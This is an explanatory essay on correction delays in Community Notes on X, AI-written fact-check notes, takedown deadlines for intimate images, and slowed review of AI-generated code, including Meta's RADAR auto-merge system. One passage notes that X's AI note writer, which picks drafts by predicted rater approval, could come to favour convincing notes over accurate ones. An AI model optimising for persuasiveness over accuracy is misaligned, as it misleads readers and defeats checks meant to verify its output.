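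curl cannot even refuse minor vulnerability reports for good. Software vulnerabilities receive public identifiers through a system called the CVE program, and if curl declines to issue one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it. The maintainers therefore chose to share the work. Since October 26, 2026, they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. The attackers themselves submit nothing to curl, so no limit on submissions slows them down.

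## Whether faster correction limits the spread of false content

Limits on submissions do little against false posts on social media, where checks come after release and have little time to prevent harm. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) found from view counts that a typical tweet gets half of its views within about 80 minutes. Views come fastest 72 seconds after posting, and about 95% of tweets get hardly any new views after a day. By the earlier test of 1.44 half-lives, speed matters more than accuracy for a typical tweet once a check takes about two hours.

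In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported in *Science* that false news spread faster and more broadly than true news, which *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) cites among the reasons for fact-checking. The false stories also produced larger and deeper cascades, the trees of reposts that grow from a single post. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in 2021 and found that the differences in shape disappeared when they compared false and true cascades of equal size, according to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025). False stories still reached more people, but a platform probably cannot recognise one from the shape of its cascade and has to check whether what the post claims is true.

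### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), relies on volunteers to correct false content. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

1. A user joins as a rater. The account must be at least six months old, with a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. Raters who prove reliable may also write notes.
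2. A writer proposes a note that adds context to a post. At first only contributors can see it, and its status is "Needs More Ratings".
3. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. An algorithm looks for agreement among raters who have disagreed in the past.
5. If such raters agree that the note is helpful, X shows it to everyone beneath the post. If they agree that it is unhelpful, its status becomes "Not Helpful". Without agreement, it keeps its first status.

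The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then fits this equation to all the ratings, as Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for most of their approval and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X's main scoring model requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

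The model also holds back notes with few ratings. In effect, it adds about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note:

helpfulness score = average support × ratings ÷ (ratings + 9)

Average support is a note's average rating after the model adjusts for raters' generosity and viewpoint. A note with average support of 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach a score of 0.40. At 0.6 it needs 18, and at 0.5 it needs 36. This requirement stops a few friends from getting a note published on their own, but it also delays good notes until enough people have rated them. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

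### Hours to write, hours to vote

Two studies by overlapping teams measured the delay for notes on health posts in English. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covered posts with health claims in their text. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) has newer figures and also covered claims in images and videos.

| | Wu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
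| Data up to | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Health notes | 30,791 | 48,295 |
| Median time from post to first note | 10.4 hours | 6.1 to 7.1 hours |
| Median time from note to verdict | 7.2 hours | 6.4 to 7.3 hours |
| Notes still at "Needs More Ratings" | 87.9% | 86.9% |

Writers may not have become any faster. The newer data extend only ten weeks further, and Fu and colleagues timed only notes that eventually got a verdict, while Wu and colleagues appear to have timed first notes whether or not they got one. Early notes reach people while a post is still popular, so they probably collect ratings more easily and are overrepresented in Fu and colleagues' figures. Both teams could measure voting times only for notes with a verdict, and those times are almost the same.

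Some waits are also much longer than the median. In the older data, one in ten first notes arrived more than 49 hours after the post, and one in ten verdicts came more than 76 hours after the note. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours from post to displayed note across all topics. Professional fact-checkers can be slower still. During the 2022 US midterm elections, they published their checks a median of four days after a false narrative first appeared.

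Notes often rely on that slower work. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found links to professional fact-checks in at least 5% of English notes and in 7% of those rated helpful. Notes on posts linked to broader narratives or conspiracy theories were especially likely to cite them. A volunteer can answer an old rumour quickly because somebody else has already spent days checking it. When an image or link has already received a note, X automatically attaches the same note to new posts that contain it. This removes nearly all of the delay, but it works only for repeated material.

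### What a displayed note changes

Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined posts without a displayed note into a comparison whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed almost the same path until the note appeared. Relative to this comparison, the note cut reposts over the next 48 hours by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%.

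Measured over a post's whole life, the cuts were much smaller, at 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. The two sets of results fit together once one allows for timing:

cut in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × cut in later reposts

About 25% of reposts were still to come when the average note appeared, and 46.1% of 25% is 11.6%. The table below repeats this calculation for notes of different speeds. Its middle column follows from the other two figures.

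| Note appears after | Cut in later reposts | Reposts still to come | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| more than 47 hours | 6.2% | about 2% | 0.1% |

During the first two days, notes lose most of their value because fewer reposts are left to prevent, while their effect on each later reader declines only a little. Very late notes may even draw attention back to an old post. In the slowest group, later views rose by 13.6% and replies by 27%. Posts that get fast notes may differ from the others in ways that also affect reposting, so the timing of the notes may not explain all of the difference in the table.

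Posts with displayed notes still had about 41% of their views to come when the note appeared. The 80-minute half-life of a typical tweet would imply that less than 0.1% were left after 17.6 hours, but these posts are unusually popular, with an average of 2.7 million views, and they keep their audience for longer.

The small cut in views understates the effect of notes, because most people who would have seen the post later still saw it, but with a correction underneath. If all of them had read and believed the note, it would have prevented up to 41% of the harm from views instead of 5.5%. The real figure is probably in between, since some readers ignore notes, and Slaughter and colleagues warn that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it later, even if they doubted it at first.

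Other research found little effect on total engagement. Borenstein and colleagues point out that Yuwei Chuai and colleagues reported a 61% average reduction in the spread of misleading posts in one study and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another. Laprevotte cites evidence that the programme's gradual roll-out reduced total engagement only slightly. A note can greatly reduce the reposts that follow it but make little difference across the platform, because most misleading posts never get a note and the rest get one late. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, 17% of posts with a proposed note had one displayed. If these posts had all been equally popular, an 11.6% cut for 17% of them would have reduced total reposts by only about 2%, which a study could easily miss.

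### Why faster writing is not enough

Fu and colleagues built EvoNote, an AI system that researches and writes a health note in under two minutes on average. They acknowledge that faster writing does not shorten the vote that follows. With the older medians, instant writing would cut the total delay from about 17.6 hours to 7.2, and any further cut would have to come from a faster vote. A 7.2-hour delay would move a typical note from the second row of the table above to the first and might double its effect on total reposts.

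Many notes never receive enough ratings to be shown. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unresolved notes that had met the main model's other conditions. About a third already had high enough average support and lacked only the number of ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third. Notes that stop receiving ratings this early will probably never appear.

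The supply of ratings also depends on a small group. Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of raters give about 80% of all ratings, and that the most active are more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without a small fraction of these raters, the set of displayed notes changed substantially.

Raters also seem to avoid difficult claims. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 people to judge how believable 2,250 posts about vaccines were and how hard they would be to fact-check. All the posts had at least one proposed note. X displayed a note on 9.3% of the posts judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those judged hardest. The rate was lowest, at 4.6%, for posts judged both hard to check and believable. Contributors had written just as many notes for the hard posts, but the best note on a post in the hardest group received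 about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on one in the easiest group.

Among posts whose notes were displayed, difficulty had no clear effect on how quickly the note appeared. Raters' reluctance therefore reduces coverage without adding to the measured delay, and a platform that tracked only the average time to display would miss the problem. Wack and colleagues call the cause laziness, but skipping a claim may be sensible if the alternative is to guess. Notes on hard claims also cited fewer sources, so some may have deserved less support. The two people who judged each post often disagreed about its difficulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

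X has tried to direct volunteers' attention with a button for requesting a note. Pilarski and Pröllochs compared experienced writers, who could see the requests, with other writers, who could not. Seeing a request led experienced writers to produce notes at a 32% higher rate on average. Requests that appeared 12 to 24 hours after a post had the largest effect, doubling the rate, while the effect of requests in the first six hours was too small to establish. Notes on these posts still came an average of 11.4 hours after posting. Requests thus bring more notes to popular posts, but mostly after much of the harm has occurred.

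Changing the voting rule could also help with coverage. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the votes for it are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those for several notes that X has already published. A note fails if a rejected note had support at least as strong, or if one more hostile vote would disqualify it. In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule accepted 35,945 that X had not published. A representative sample of raters had found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule accepted. But the new rule missed about a quarter of the notes X published, and it was only 0.9 hours faster at the median for notes that both rules accepted. No one has tried it on live posts, where people might change how they vote.

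### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, while leaving the decision to human raters. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, reports that the number of notes reaching "Helpful" status each day rose by 86% in about a year. The team's own AI system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of helpful notes in June 2026 while using 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones. Some of those posts might otherwise have received a human note, and the programme changed in other ways during the year, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

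The system is designed for scarce votes and short half-lives. It works on the newest posts first within each queue, so that a backlog does not delay notes on the posts with the most views still to come. It skips posts that too few people will see, because a note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of being displayed. It also deletes its own notes when early votes suggest they will fail. X limits every AI writer according to its record. A writer whose helpful notes exceed its unhelpful ones by 10% of its total may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a margin of 20% may submit 500. These limits apply the idea that producers should have to restrict what they send to checkers.

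Waiting for more evidence still delays correction. X sorts candidate posts into feeds, and the smallest contains posts that several users have asked to have checked. It has the highest share of posts that will end up with a helpful note, but posts reach it later. The largest feed is more than fifty times as large and offers earlier access to posts with weaker signs of a problem. An AI writer can use it only after building a record of success.

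*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an outside field test, also found that AI can write acceptable notes. Of the AI writer's notes, 13% reached "Helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes, but only 1.1% ended up "Not Helpful", compared with 4.1%. Average helpfulness scores were similar. The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score regardless of quality. Its lower rate of "Helpful" notes may therefore be due more to late submission than to poor writing.

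The accuracy of these notes is harder to determine. Wu and colleagues found that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Only 73% of the human notes that the crowd had rated helpful passed the researchers' own automated test of relevance, correctness and helpfulness. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Both figures can be right, because a true note can fail the automated test if it cites a poor source or explains the problem badly. Fu and colleagues report that an AI judge preferred EvoNote's notes to human ones in 90% of comparisons. In a blind test, people agreed with the judge's overall preferences 91% of the time, but this does not show that medical experts would find as few errors in EvoNote's notes.

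The crowd's weakness for fluent writing could matter more as AI writers improve. The Community Writer drafts up to three notes with each of two models, one of which was further trained on Community Notes data. It then uses a predictor of raters' reactions to choose the best note from each model. This is best-of-N selection with an imperfect verifier, so over time it could favour convincing notes over accurate ones. Miller and colleagues provide no evidence that this has happened. The share of notes that raters find helpful could not reveal it, because the system is designed to maximise that share. Experts would have to check a random sample of the displayed notes.

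### Replies as an early warning

People often dispute a misleading post in the replies long before anyone writes a Community Note. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, analysed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts. They trained a model to find replies that contradict a post and give a reason or evidence. The first such reply came after a median of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note.

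The model was 91% accurate on a test of 100 replies. Only 15 of the replies were corrective, so a model that never flagged anything would have been 85% accurate. The model's score of 0.67 on a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, shows that it does better than that. However, it only detects attempts to correct a post, which may themselves be wrong.

A single corrective reply is weak evidence that a post is false. Within two hours, 99.3% of the misleading posts had at least one, but so did 79.4% of posts for which nobody had written or requested a note. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 posts are false and that these rates apply. A platform that flagged every post with a corrective reply would quickly catch all or nearly all of the false ones, but it would also flag about 786 of the other 990, which is too many false alarms for the check to be useful.

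The proportion of corrective replies may be more informative. Corrective replies made up 15% of replies to the misleading posts and only 1.5% of replies to the posts without notes or requests. But that comparison group had just 100 posts, and some of them may have been false too. The proportion was 20% for posts with a proposed note that X never displayed, so a high proportion seems to be a better sign that a post is disputed than that it is false. A platform could use the proportion to decide which posts to check first or to hold while they spread, but organised groups would then have a reason to post fake corrections under true claims.

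### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

For some content, even a fast correction does little good. Labeling a sexual image as fake does not restore the privacy or dignity of the person it shows. The US Take It Down Act therefore requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, and any copies within 48 hours of a request, according to official advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

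The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, the FTC asks people to report any platform that has not acted after 48 hours. Enforcement thus relies partly on victims, who have to find the image, ask the platform to remove it and then complain to the FTC if it doesn't.

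A typical tweet receives almost all of its views within 48 hours. Intimate images can do harm for much longer, because people save them, repost them and search for them by the victim's name. Removal after two days can still prevent much of that later harm, but the deadline doesn't cover the time before the victim discovers the image. If the victim takes five days to find it, a platform can comply fully and still leave the image up for a week. Tools that recognise copies of a known image could shorten the time that later uploads stay up, much as X reuses notes on repeated pictures.

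Moderators can also often decide faster than fact-checkers, because they need to establish only whether the image is intimate and whether the person in it consented, not whether a claim is true. A dishonest takedown request could still lead a hurried platform to remove a lawful picture.

### How much is delay, coverage or accuracy

The figures from Slaughter and colleagues allow a rough comparison of possible improvements to Community Notes. As before, the calculation assumes that all posts with a proposed note are misleading and equally popular, and that notes would work as well on posts that now lack them.

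| Change | Total reposts prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| X displays notes on twice as many posts | 3.9% |
| Every displayed note is as early as the fastest quarter | 4.2% |
| Displayed notes stop all later reposts | 4.3% |
| X displays the same notes at the moment of posting | 7.8% |
| X displays a note on every post, at the present speed | 11.6% |

Missing coverage accounts for the largest loss, and delay for the second largest. Doubling coverage would have about the same effect as bringing every note into the fastest group, so the better choice depends on which is easier. Doing both would prevent 8.4% of reposts, because the additional notes would also arrive earlier. These figures describe 2023, and AI writers have since improved coverage. The calculation also leaves out false posts for which nobody proposed a note, so it understates the coverage problem.

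Part of the coverage problem is a shortage of checking capacity. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than ten ratings, so most had little chance of display whatever their quality. Raters can also fail to recognise a good note. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, cited by Wack and colleagues, the voting system suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes, and coordinated groups making up 5% to 20% of raters could block notes on topics they chose. These failures lower the detection rate.

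False alarms are rarer, mainly because of the vote. X could end the voting delay by displaying every proposed note immediately, but readers would then see almost as many notes that raters had rejected as notes they had approved, and many more on which they had not agreed. Among human-written notes that had received at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% ended up "Helpful" and 9.0% "Not Helpful", according to Miller and colleagues, though not every unhelpful note is false.

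## Why review of AI-written code has slowed

The main harm from a backlog of unreviewed AI-written code is that it delays good work. Open-source projects such as DataFusion can turn submissions away, but a company that pays for coding agents wants to use the agents' code in its products.

The remedy depends on why the queue formed. If there is simply more code, each pull request waits longer for review but takes no longer to review. If the code is worse, reviewers send more of it back. And if too few people know the code well enough to judge it, pull requests wait for those people even when other developers are free.

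### Firms before and after they adopted agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 4 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose two firms each submit 100 pull requests in February, and one adopts agents in March and the other in September. In August the first submits 140 and the second 115. The second firm's growth suggests how much the first would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect is 25 pull requests rather than 40. The study combines many such comparisons.

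The estimate is right only if the firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that a firm's growth has little to do with when it adopts agents, because security checks, legal approval and trial runs take much longer at some firms than at others. A firm that bought agents because it expected a busy year would still bias the estimate.

They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code to a developer, and agents, which complete longer tasks with less supervision.

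| | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished work | no significant change | no significant change |

The researchers measured finished work by counting the tasks and projects that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. A task counts as resolved once its code is in use. The estimates for agents rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but a gain of 5% or 10% is still possible. If tasks became larger, that could also have hidden some growth, but the average time that a model predicted tasks would take did not change.

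Chen and Stratton also found no clear change in employment. Their data can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers, but the data contain no evidence that the review queue grew because firms laid off reviewers.

### What reviewers sent back

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the August version's figures. Average review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request by 35%, and the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes from 13% to 25%. A French report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, also gives the 49% figure.

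At a firm that used to open 100 pull requests a month, reviewers would have requested changes to 13 and passed the other 87 without changes. After adopting agents, the firm opens 123, and reviewers request changes to about 31 and pass 92. The 23 extra pull requests yield only about five more that pass without changes. Many of the others will merge later, after more work by the author and the reviewer.

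Pipeline Mag concludes that the problem is probably the quality of the drafts. The average pull request did not become significantly larger, so reviewers weren't simply reading more code in each one. If poor drafts are the problem, hiring more reviewers would ease the delay without fixing its cause.

But higher volume could explain the longer delay even if quality had not fallen. The share of workers who review code rose by 14%, while pull requests rose by 23%, so each reviewer has about 8% more to check. For the reviewer in the earlier queueing example, who was busy four-fifths of the time, 8% more arrivals would lengthen the average delay by almost half. However, volume alone would not lead reviewers to request changes more often.

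Stricter rules might explain why review has slowed. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-written code after such code had caused outages. Reviewers who apply a higher standard will send back more pull requests even if the drafts are as good as before.

The 35% rise in comments per pull request is also ambiguous, because AI tools may have written most of the extra comments. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools, which wrote 23.3% of review comments. Suppose a firm's reviewers used to write 100 comments on a given number of pull requests, and the same number now receives 135. If AI tools wrote 23.3% of those, people wrote about 104, only slightly more than before. This assumes that the 35% rise includes comments by AI tools and that these tools wrote none earlier.

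### Waiting for the person who knows the code

On the junior engineer's project, only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week. A pull request submitted at a random moment would wait three and a half days on average for a first look, and a request for changes would add another week. If 13% of pull requests needed a second look, the average delay would be 4.4 days. At 25%, it would be about 5.3 days, roughly a fifth longer. Poor drafts therefore cause more delay where reviewers are scarce, though in this example they would not explain a 49% rise.

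Chen and Stratton revised their paper on November 14, using data up to August 2026 from 720,542 developers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new results. The sample and period differ from those of the August version, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show a trend.

| November version | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
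| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Before reading the revision, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it with little scrutiny. He now concludes that reviewers at the typical firm in the study are reading code more carefully and catching bad code before it reaches customers. The steady number of bug reports fits this view. However, Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms which pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

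The labour figures fit his view less well. If they measure working time, firms spent 43.4% more time on 35.7% more pull requests, which is only about 6% more time per pull request. But active review took 58.5% longer, so much of that period may have passed while reviewers did other work or waited for authors to make changes. In that case, pull requests mainly wait longer at every step, and reviewers read them only slightly more closely.

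In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A company with a hundred developers may have only three who understand its payment system, and a newly hired reviewer must learn the system before they can help. Firms might shorten some waits by letting developers who know the code less well review simple changes, but those developers would probably miss more errors.

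Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case. These results depend on how the model represents coding and review. Woodruff fears that such a large potential gain will tempt firms to make review merely look faster, for example by letting more changes through automatically. The average time to approval would fall just as it would with better tools, and it might take months to tell which had caused the drop.

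### From commits to releases

Output levels off in the first simulation because faster coding cannot replace the work that comes after it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to estimate how strong this limit is. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

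Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller at stages closer to finished software.

| Measure of activity | With all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
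| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Much of the drop in the effect happens before anyone reviews the code. The effect falls from 17.3 times for lines of code to 2.8 times for commits, probably because each commit contains far more code. Review can explain only some of the later fall from pull requests to releases. Some of that fall may come from how output is counted, because a project that publishes a new version every month can double the improvements in each one without making more releases.

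Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0.25, if human effort becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI output, producers use only about 0.25% more AI output per unit of human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean fixed proportions, such as one driver for each lorry.

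Their model uses a standard formula for combining two inputs. With an elasticity of 0.25 and, for illustration, equal weight on both inputs, it becomes:

output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

| AI output | Human effort | Resulting output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling AI output raises the result by 21%, and even unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. With the doubling, the next stage receives 21% more input, and if human effort there stays the same, its output rises by about 9%. At a third stage, the gain falls to 4%.

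The elasticity doesn't show which kind of human work is scarce. Besides reviewing code, people decide what to build, combine changes and prepare releases, and any of these could delay a project even when its reviewers have time to spare. The estimate could also change if AI took over more of this work.

Faster review might not lead to much more useful software. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of them, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

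### Whether pull requests have grown

Pipeline Mag's argument about poor drafts depends on the size of pull requests. Demirer and colleagues report that lines of code rose to 17.3 times their former level and pull requests to only 2.5 times, which implies that the average pull request became about seven times as long. This ratio is rough because it compares two separate averages, but it points to a large increase.

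Pull requests also grew at Meta, where the lines of code in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51% (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Multiplied together, these figures suggest about three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

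Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant change in pull request size may still be right for the firms they studied. They estimated the effect of adoption after allowing for growth at other firms, whereas Meta's figures include everything that changed during the year. Chen and Stratton's August data also end in March 2026. But reviewers elsewhere seem to face longer pull requests, so the extra time they need isn't by itself evidence of poorer drafts.

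### What reviewers at Microsoft report

In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Fifty-six percent said that keeping up with the number and pace of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier.

| Problem | Occurs in at least half of cases | More often with AI | Less often with AI |
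|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The clearest increase was in the size of code changes. The evidence that drafts got worse is mixed. Respondents reported seeing subtly incorrect code more often, but the same kinds of mistake recurred less often. They reported no clear change in how often they found problems that the author should have caught. Descriptions of changes improved, but authors became less able to answer questions about their code.

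The answers also give some reason to doubt Woodruff's optimism about closer reading. Nearly half of respondents said it had become more common for them to review code less thoroughly than they wanted. These are memories and impressions from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part, but counting comments or hours could easily miss this change.

AI reviewers had not solved the problem. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up. Respondents who used AI for review themselves reported slightly more difficulty. This doesn't show that AI made their work harder, because overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to try it. The comparison also included relatively few non-users, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review.

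Even so, 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, and only 11% said AI had slowed it down. Both results can be true. If AI cuts the time for each pull request by a quarter while the number of pull requests rises by half, total review time still increases by 12.5%.

Respondents found it more helpful when their organisation set aside time and resources for review, or moved some of the work to code authors. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors run an AI review and fix the problems it finds before they ask a colleague to review the code. The colleague then receives code with fewer obvious errors.

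The shortage of qualified reviewers could also grow. Respondents agreed, by 62% to 19%, that their exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring. One interviewee described being a go-between for other people's language models. Less mentoring could add to the loss of training for junior staff that Catalini and colleagues fear.

### Quick merges in open-source projects

Fast approval of agents' pull requests does not rule out a review bottleneck, because agents may receive easier work than people do. At Meta, an agent called RACER makes well-defined changes such as removing unused code, and 59% of its merged changes needed no human revisions.

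Agents' pull requests can seem to merge faster than people's just because more of them are simple. Suppose that simple pull requests merge after one hour and difficult ones after 48 hours, whoever wrote them. If 90% of agents' pull requests are simple but only half of people's are, agents' pull requests take 5.7 hours to merge on average and people's take 24.5 hours. Agents' pull requests then seem to merge more than four times as fast, even though reviewers treat both groups alike. A fair comparison would match pull requests by task and project as well as length, because earlier studies disagree about whether short ones merge faster.

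Skipping review can have the same effect, since a developer who owns a repository can start an agent and merge its work a minute later without reading it. Average merge times also leave out every pull request that maintainers reject or ignore, so a tool can have a short average merge time even if most of its pull requests are never merged.

Review in open-source projects may be getting lighter whether or not AI agents are present. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. The comparison can't fully rule out AI as a cause, because developers in the second group may have used AI tools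 that left no visible trace.

Pull requests were better prepared after agents arrived. Their descriptions became 76.8% longer, and testing improved somewhat. This fits the Microsoft respondents' view that descriptions now give more of the context they need. Lighter review therefore isn't necessarily worse, since some reviewers may have had better evidence. Awan measured reviewers' behaviour, which isn't enough to determine how many faults they missed.

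### How Meta's RADAR decides what to merge

Meta has gone further than adding AI comments to human reviews by letting its RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system review changes and merge some of them with no human reviewer. A diff is Meta's name for a pull request. Adams and colleagues at Meta describe the system's series of filters.

| Stage | What RADAR does |
|---|---|
| Source | Identifies whether a person or a bot wrote the change and, if a bot, which tool |
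| Eligibility | Checks the author's role and experience, or the tool's safety record |
| Fixed rules | Excludes open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law and changes that require extra reviews |
| Risk score | Uses a machine-learning model to predict whether the change will cause trouble |
| AI review | Has a language model read the code and look for signs of danger |
| Merge | Merges the change, lets its author do so, or sends it to a human reviewer |

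The rules depend on the source of the change. Some tools make exactly specified changes without a language model, such as renaming a function throughout the code. People approve such a tool once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. RACER works from preset instructions called runbooks, and each runbook is judged separately. In the past 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few changes undone or rejected, and merged enough changes to judge it by. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.

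The risk score ranks changes from safest to riskiest, and a threshold of P20 means that only the safest 20% qualify. The default threshold is P5 for changes written by people, P20 for most RACER runbooks and other AI bots, and P50 for trusted runbooks. Each part of the company can set its own thresholds, and one effectively ignores the score for bots and relies on the AI review.

The AI reviewer approves a change only if every part of it falls into a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of danger, such as a logic error or a security hole, it sends the change to a person. Approved changes from bots merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. For changes written by people, RADAR first decides whether the author may merge now and have a colleague review the code afterwards. A stricter test then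 decides whether to waive that review.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. Developers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes one-third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

### Why low incident rates do not show safer review

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so those changes should have a low incident rate even if its review adds nothing. Adams and colleagues give an example of how the risk score can perform, in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. That group causes incidents at six times the average rate and the other 90% at about 0.44 times the average, so the two rates differ by a factor of more than 13 before any review. RADAR also applies several other filters, so selection could account for much of the fifty-fold difference.

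The rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Some of those may never have reached production, in which case they couldn't have caused an incident.

Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, as Adams and colleagues report in a footnote. That is reassuring, but the experts were judging in hindsight. Meta could learn more by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results with those for similar changes that RADAR handles alone. The sample would have to be large because incidents are rare among these changes.

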